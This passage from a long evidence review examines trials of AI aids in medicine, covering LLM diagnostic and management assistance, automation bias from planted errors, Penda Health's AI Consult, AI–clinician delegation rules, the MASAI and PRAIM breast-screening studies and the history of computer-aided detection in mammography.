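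But purpose-built tools don't always help. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, then consulted either Prof. Valmed, a certified language-model tool, or conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Doctors using the AI took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those using search. Yesil Science describes this as speeding up confident mistakes, which seems harsh, since the doctors using search were wrong about as often.

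Medical students gained far more in another rheumatology trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026). Students with a language model got 77.5% of their diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students without a model did about as well as the ALLIANCE doctors with search, so a lower starting point does not obviously explain the students' larger gain. Students may be more willing to accept a model's answer, but the cases and tools also differed between the trials.

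### Decisions about what to do next

A second trial led by Goh, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), studied management decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. These often depend on more than the diagnosis. A large lung nodule found by chance may call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans in one with a short life expectancy. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. Graders gave points for appropriate decisions but did not deduct any for wrong ones.

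| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 74% | 35.7% |
| Usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted gain from access (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted change in time per case | −82 seconds (not significant) | +119 seconds |

The first three rows give medians for the diagnosis trial and means for the management trial.

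The two results may be compatible. The estimated gains differ by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6, so chance could explain the gap. On the scale of the meta-analysis, the gains are roughly 0.1 and 0.4, on either side of the pooled estimate of 0.22.

If the difference is real, GPT-4's advantage over doctors does not explain it. Working alone, GPT-4 outscored doctors using their usual resources by 16 points in diagnosis but only about 7 in management. Yet doctors given access to GPT-4 gained an eighth of that advantage in diagnosis and almost nine-tenths of it in management.

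A more likely reason is that doctors can accept management advice without giving up their own ideas. A doctor who favours one diagnosis has to abandon it to adopt the model's, but can add a suggested test or phone call to an existing plan. The scoring rewarded such additions. Longer answers earned more points, and adjusting for length cut the gain from 6.5 to 3.7 points. An unnecessary test would have carried no penalty in the trial, although it can harm a real patient. Graders assessed harm separately and rated 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it as potentially causing severe harm, so the extra material does not seem to have been dangerous.

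*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that the difference could also have come from the information available to doctors and how they interacted with the model.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

The Goh trials do not show what happens when the model is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in a chatbot's suggestions, as researchers had done with imaging software. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the design. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. One randomly chosen group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with clinically significant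 errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors were in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, and the group that received errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The harm in the affected cases was probably much larger than the average difference between the groups. If doctors consulted the model in 70% of cases and half of its suggestions were wrong, they saw a wrong suggestion in about 35% of cases. Each point lost on average would then mean a loss of nearly three points in the cases where they saw an error.

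However, everyone in the trial could use the model, so the difference does not isolate the harm from wrong advice. Dratsch's mammography experiment has the same limitation. Everyone had also taken the course, which evidently did not fully protect doctors from the errors but may have made them less vulnerable.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Some newer tools cite sources, which doctors can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer using Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The study was not a randomised trial. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it and gave a final answer.

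The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The table covers the cases where either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Doctor's view of the citations | CORA right: doctor switched to its answer | CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
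| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues treat the fall from 92% to 35% as a safety risk, which it is for the patients concerned, but deferring to a supported answer was a sensible policy overall. When doctors saw support, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements, and the doctors' final answers were right in 101. Even when they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 and the doctors in 40. The study's figures imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more than the doctors who used it.

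These results do not prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the sources after reading the answer, and those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources generously. The most worrying figure, 35%, rests on only 23 decisions.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult during real patient visits. Most Penda clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and often work without a senior colleague to consult.

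AI Consult runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a key field in the patient's electronic record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can override. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

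The strongest evidence on AI Consult comes from a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics worked with or without the tool, by random assignment. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis.

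Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

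The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest benefit. Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Missing such a defect might not cause a treatment failure within two weeks.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the AI group's records more highly, with 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy the model's text into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure, for example, did not differ significantly between the groups.

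The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918, unsafe or inappropriate in 42, and neutral in the rest. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified.

| Clinician's response to the red alert | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

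By this standard, clinicians should have overridden far fewer red alerts. The experts may have been too strict, since they saw the AI's advice but not the patient. A clinician might know, for instance, that a patient would refuse a test. But such reasons would have to be very common to justify most of the 232 complete overrides.

### The earlier Penda study and OpenAI's part in it

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had reported more encouraging results from the same network. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

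In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates depend heavily on the rater, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

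In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had this information for only about 38% of patients.

Access to alerts made little difference at first. Both groups left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, although one group could not see them. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% after the coaching began.

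Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts encourages them to agree with the AI even when it is wrong. In this case the alerts were informative, as raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red and 21% where it was green. But they also found treatment errors in 34% of visits with a green treatment result, so the absence of an alert is not strong reassurance.

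The randomised trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason its results were weaker. It also began four days after the earlier study ended. Clinicians had learned to avoid some errors while using the tool, and the share of visits that triggered a red alert had fallen from 45% to 35%. If some of those clinicians were then in the trial's control group, this learning would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

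OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the 2025 study, took part in its analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several OpenAI employees were co-authors. The Gates Foundation funded the randomised trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

### Whether stronger models need fewer overrides

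All the models named here are now well behind the best available. On questions that Chanda and colleagues wrote from recent case reports, Llama 4 was right 51.3% of the time without a literature search and GPT-5 was right 77.1% of the time. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model either. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a new Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. But clinics may not always use the strongest model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is hard to act on if it arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

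A more accurate model is right more often when it disagrees with doctors, so they have less reason to override it. A strong model rarely did harm in the pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), although that model read images and did not write text. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings (2.3%). With AI, pathologists corrected 477 of their own errors and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 32 readings, adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of them.

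None of these studies compared how often doctors caught the errors of a weaker and a stronger model on the same cases. The closest evidence comes from the CORA study, in which doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 2 of 25 (8%) when none did. At those rates, a model whose errors all seemed well supported would mislead doctors about as often as a model that made eight times as many errors, all without apparent support. Among the 192 questions that three doctors rated, about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had a citation that most of the raters considered supportive.

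## Dividing cases between AI and clinicians, in calculations and in breast screening

Clinicians in many of these experiments used AI advice poorly, so a hospital might get better results by showing it to them for only some cases. A delegation rule can leave some cases to the AI and send others to a clinician, with or without AI advice. Researchers have calculated how such rules would perform on stored cases. Screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have tried partial versions with more than 300,000 women, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

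### Weighing errors against reading time

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a delegation rule from the answers their 227 radiologists gave with and without AI. The rule assigns each chest X-ray according to the AI's predicted probability of a finding. At each level of that probability, the researchers estimated how many mistakes the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI would make. They then chose the option with the lowest total cost:

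total cost = *m* × (missed findings + ½ × false alarms) + reading cost

Here *m* is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. The factor of one half is the weight the radiologists gave to a false alarm. A reading costs about $10, roughly what the researchers paid per patient. It costs the same with AI, because the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists noticeably faster. A decision by the AI alone costs nothing.

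The rule therefore uses a radiologist only where the reading prevents enough mistakes to justify its cost. If a missed finding costs $100, a $10 reading has to prevent at least one miss, or two false alarms, in every ten X-rays. If a missed finding costs $10,000, preventing one miss in 1,000 X-rays is enough.

For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case when a missed finding costs less than $100. When the cost is high enough, radiologists take part in about 51% of cases and read most of those without AI. The higher costs are more relevant, since a missed pneumonia presumably costs far more than $100. Even the division with the fewest mistakes saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per patient, and it results in fewer mistakes than having radiologists read every X-ray alone.

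Assisted readings are rare under this rule because AI advice helped radiologists mainly in cases where the AI was more accurate alone. When the AI's predicted probability was below 20%, its advice made radiologists more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists outperformed the AI, but they did better without seeing the prediction.

The assignment would be very different for an ideal reader who followed Bayes' rule. Seeing the AI's prediction never makes such a reader do worse, so the share of cases that go to a reader with AI rises steeply once a missed finding costs more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases, because the reader would always reach the same decision as the AI and paying for a reading would gain nothing.

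The calculation treats one finding at a time, so it probably overstates the savings. A radiologist's $10 reading covers every finding on the X-ray, and a single uncertain finding is enough to require it. If two findings each independently needed a radiologist in 51% of patients, 76% of patients would need one. The 51% applies only to CheXpert, and a newer model would presumably need radiologists for fewer cases.

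Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested two remedies besides delegation for the errors in the experiment, in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Clinicians could learn to reason better about probabilities, or developers could train models to focus on information that clinicians don't already use. Such a model might perform worse on its own but add more to a radiologist's judgement, because its evidence would overlap less with the radiologist's.

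### Learning when to defer

A hospital can also learn a delegation rule from its own records. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe a Google system called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, but not the images.

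CoDoC learns from these records whether the model or the clinicians have been more reliable at each score. The figures in this simplified example are invented.

| Model's score for disease | Model right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 99% | 97% | Model |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 70% | 85% | Clinicians |
| Above 0.7 | 92% | 88% | Model |

A new patient with a score of 0.05 would get the model's answer, while one with a score of 0.4 would go to the clinicians. The middle range is wide in this example because the model is much weaker there. It would shrink if the model were better or the clinicians less accurate.

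Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from the UK, where two readers examine each image and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than this procedure while missing the same share of cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% without missing more disease, but only with three of the five commercial models tested.

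Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting of this research "hypothetical" in its announcement. The clinicians had given their opinions before CoDoC existed, so the test could not show whether they would read differently if given only the cases that were difficult for the model.

Clinicians in such a system do not see the model's score, so they cannot anchor on it or count the same evidence twice. But the system does not combine the two opinions on a case, and in Agarwal's experiment combining them could have ranked patients better than the AI alone. Choosing between the two opinions makes sense when clinicians combine them badly.

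The method can extend beyond yes-or-no diagnoses. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* (2025) describes a rule for choosing between a radiologist's and a model's assessment of how scarred a liver is. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. The rule reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

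### Designing a rule around how people respond

A designer also has to decide how much of the AI's prediction to show when a person takes a case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that one curve can be enough to make this decision. The curve, *V*(*x*), gives the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see an AI probability of *x*.

If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated and it gives a statement probability *x* of being true, the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Suppose it gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time. The AI should decide alone, because it is right 95% of the time. If it gives 60% and people who see that figure are right 75% of the time, a person should decide. The designer does not need to know why people respond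 as they do, but the method relies on their accuracy at each AI probability staying the same when the rule for dividing cases changes.

The researchers tested this assumption by having people judge whether factual statements were true, with probabilities from GPT-4o to help them. They measured the curve, used it to predict the accuracy of five designs, and ran all five in a second experiment. Each design's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. In the best design, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's probability. Hiding the probability in those remaining cases made no detectable difference to accuracy, which resembles the radiology result.

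When a person had to make every decision, however, showing the AI's probability helped significantly. A simpler display with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. The value of AI advice therefore depends on whether the AI may decide any cases alone, because once it has decided the cases it is confident about, its predictions for the rest give a person little information.

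The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. People would receive far fewer cases, and the best division would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. Fact-checking by members of the public is very different from radiology, but a hospital could use the same method to work out how to change its own rule for dividing cases when it buys a better model.

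### The MASAI trial in Sweden

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden, tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found among almost 106,000 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022.

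In the AI group, a commercial model called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious regions on images scoring 8 or more. Readers could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

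*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last round.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
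|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost no additional false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue.

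The effect on interval cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that replacing most second readings with AI did not make screening much worse, but it does not establish that fewer women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings.

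The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The randomised groups should have had similar numbers of tumours, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment. Others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them, although the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

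These slower cancers also account for much of the rise in sensitivity, which is the share of screening and interval cancers that were found at screening. Even with the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

Radiologists in the AI group often overrode the software, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest risk category despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 or so would have increased the number of recalls by more than a third. Judged by interval cancers, about 80% of the overrides would have been right even if all 82 had occurred among those women.

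The trial cannot show which part of the procedure found the extra cancers, because the risk score, the marks and the change in the number of readers were introduced together. Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted them to be slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall those with high scores.

This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a faint spot is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If one woman in 1,000 with a given score has cancer, the spot raises the probability to only 2%. If 50 in 1,000 do, it raises the probability to 51%. But that calculation treats the spot and the score as independent. If the spot caused the high score, a reader who gives both full weight makes the same mistake as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment.

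### Normal labels and a safety net in Germany

In PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast screening programme, the software advised radiologists only on the mammograms it rated least or most suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

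Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the label did not remove any cases from their queue. Each radiologist chose, for each image, whether to use the AI viewing software. The AI group consisted of 260,739 women whose mammograms were reported by at least one radiologist using that software.

| Group of recalls | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a radiologist accepted a safety-net alert | 541 | 204 | 38% |
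| Despite a "normal" label | 1,905 | 20 | 1% |
| All recalls in the AI group | 11,603 | 1,679 | 14% |

Recalls after an accepted alert therefore found cancer far more often than recalls after an overridden "normal" label, which found about one cancer in every 95. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 48%, whereas the veterinary radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Alerts may have more influence when they are rare and require a response. The study does not yet have enough follow-up to show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

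Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net. That claim is probably too strong, because an alert appeared when one radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious, and the other may have independently flagged some of the same women.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, a larger share than in MASAI. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

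### What PRAIM's design leaves uncertain

PRAIM did not assign women to the groups at random. A woman's group depended on which software her radiologist chose, and radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the mammograms labelled normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This was a serious problem because it gave the control group a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms.

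An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 mammograms labelled normal, none of which show cancer, and 1,000 others, 14 of which do. If they use the AI viewer for 800 of the normal ones and 200 of the others, they will find about 2.8 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 11.2 without it, even if the AI has no effect.

Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis when they learned of this behaviour. They reweighted the data so that the two groups had the same mix of radiologist pairs and of normal and other mammograms. The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on this adjustment, because before it the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4.

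The adjustment distinguishes only between mammograms labelled normal and all others. If radiologists also moved the most suspicious of the unlabelled images to their usual viewer, the control group still had too many cancers after adjustment, and the study understates the benefit of AI. Unmeasured differences could also favour the AI group. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI use, the difference almost disappeared. This supports the statistical method but cannot rule out such differences. MASAI's randomised result is better evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers.

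### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Neither study tested what would happen if no radiologist looked at the mammograms that software considers normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by treating every "normal" label as final. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

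Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram labelled normal and found one cancer in about 7,700 of them. Each of the two readers therefore spent roughly 84 hours per cancer found. A programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by spending those hours on higher-risk images.

Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a similar estimate from Norway, based on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If AI read the images first and radiologists read only the high-risk ones, human reading could fall by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found could be missed.

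Both estimates rely on cancers that radiologists detected, so they leave out any that the radiologists and the software both missed. They may also understate what AI could add. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), a Norwegian comparison of software versions, found that the model gave its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening. But a high score helps only if the reader recalls the woman, and MASAI's readers did not recall most of the women with the very highest scores.

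### How clinicians respond to sorted cases

All these calculations may be off because clinicians may read differently once they know why a case has reached them. The radiologists in Agarwal's study read uncertain cases mixed with easy ones, and those working without AI did not know which cases were uncertain. Under a real delegation rule, radiologists who received an X-ray would know that the AI's prediction was uncertain. That knowledge is a crude form of AI advice, and the radiologists in the study became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions.

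Sorting also changes how common disease is among the cases clinicians read. In PRAIM, about 6 in 1,000 women had a cancer found at screening, but among mammograms without a "normal" label the figure was 14 in 1,000. Readers who received only those mammograms might start to recall women more readily, or might keep the habits they formed when cancer was rarer. Both the radiology and the fact-checking researchers acknowledge that such changes could alter the best rule for dividing cases.

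Results from PRAIM hint that labelling a mammogram as normal affects how radiologists read it. Among mammograms that the software classified as normal, radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group. If the label caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, compared with the 204 they found after accepting safety-net alerts. The evidence is weak because it rests on 45 cancers in non-randomised groups, and some control readers had probably seen the label in the worklist. Simple inattention is also a less convincing explanation because recalls among women whose mammograms were classified as normal were no lower in the AI group.

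The best reply is that MASAI's results already include the effects of these reactions. Its readers knew each woman's risk score, and they found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a more general solution, showing people the AI's probability with every case they receive. If the probability is well calibrated, people learn nothing more about the AI's assessment from being sent the case. Their predictions held up in a second experiment, but no comparable test has involved clinicians.

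### When the scores change

A delegation rule depends on score thresholds, and the same score can mean something different when a hospital uses the model on different patients or equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography model in NHS breast screening. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the model found more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it influence care, the distribution of scores had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold.

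Smaller mismatches also appeared in the live studies. MASAI's software was supposed to put about 10% of mammograms in the top category, but it put only 7.2% there, so fewer women than planned had their mammograms read by two people.

A software update, like a change in the patient population, can alter how a cut-off sorts cases. In the Norwegian comparison, Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a programme that kept its old cut-off after updating would be applying a different rule from the one tested in the trial.

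Developers could argue that they can monitor and correct such changes. The company behind PRAIM's software monitored its AI models' output during the study and updated the models three times. A sudden change in the share of mammograms labelled normal is easy to spot within days.

A loss of accuracy is harder to detect, particularly if nobody reads the low-risk images. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of them, but PRAIM's radiologists found only 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms that the software classified as normal. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two detectable cancers. If the software's error rate doubled, the sample would contain three or four, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Programmes would also have to track interval cancers, which take years to appear.

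### Responsibility for unread cases

It is unclear who is responsible if software clears a mammogram that no radiologist sees and the woman later turns out to have had a cancer visible on it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that clinicians remain responsible for false alarms or missed details when they use tools that sort a radiologist's queue. That principle works when a clinician eventually reads the image, but it is harder to apply to a radiologist who never received it.

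Both screening programmes avoided this gap by keeping at least one reader for every image, but doing so gives up much of the possible time savings. A brief look at an image already labelled normal may also do more to protect the programme legally than to protect the patient.

Alternatively, responsibility could rest with the organisation that chooses the rule. Screening programmes already decide how often to invite women and how many readers to use, and those choices also miss some cancers. A programme that published its cut-off and the number of cancers it expected to miss would at least make clear who had accepted that risk. But a woman who knows that software alone cleared her mammogram may not see this as the same kind of decision. Eisemann and colleagues also say that the legal implications of replacing human readers still need assessment.

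## AI aids in routine care and their effect on clinicians over time

MASAI and PRAIM measured what AI did during its first years in a screening programme. Clinicians who work with an aid for longer may learn when to distrust it, but they may also stop paying attention to it or lose some of the skill they need to check it. Mammography has the longest record, because US radiologists have used software that marks suspicious spots since 1998. Most studies of that software are observational and compared clinics or periods with and without it, so other differences between them could explain the results.

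### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked possible cancers on a mammogram, and the radiologist then decided whether any of them needed further tests. Few US clinics used CAD until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older people, increased its payments for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

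Lehman and colleagues point out that the encouraging early studies took place in laboratories and measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. These tests did not include the radiologist's task of dismissing false marks.

Even a test with radiologists can overstate the software's benefit. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancer had appeared after a negative screening result. CAD raised the rate at which they identified cancers from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the rate at which they recalled healthy women from 16.9% to 23.9%. Across all readings, that is 58 more detections and 118 more false alarms, or about two extra false alarms for each extra detection. But about a quarter of these women had cancer. If 5 in 1,000 had it, the same changes in rates would produce about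 140 extra false alarms for each extra detection.

A large 2007 observational study of routine screening, described in AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, produced a similar figure. A team led by Joshua Fenton analysed the mammograms of more than 222,000 women at 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven facilities introduced CAD during that time. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth, while the number of cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 additional recalls for each additional cancer found.

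Fenton's data came from the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it and many mammograms were on film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Their study was also observational.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
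| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Neither difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues got the same results when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. Both studies found more in situ cancers with CAD but no more invasive ones, although the increase in Fenton's study could be due to chance. One likely reason is that CAD was good at marking calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that are often the visible sign of an in situ cancer.

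The extra recalls in Fenton's study did not appear in Lehman's. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the marks, which were almost always false. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, radiologists would have to discount 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. Radiologists who dismiss marks at that rate will probably dismiss some true ones too.

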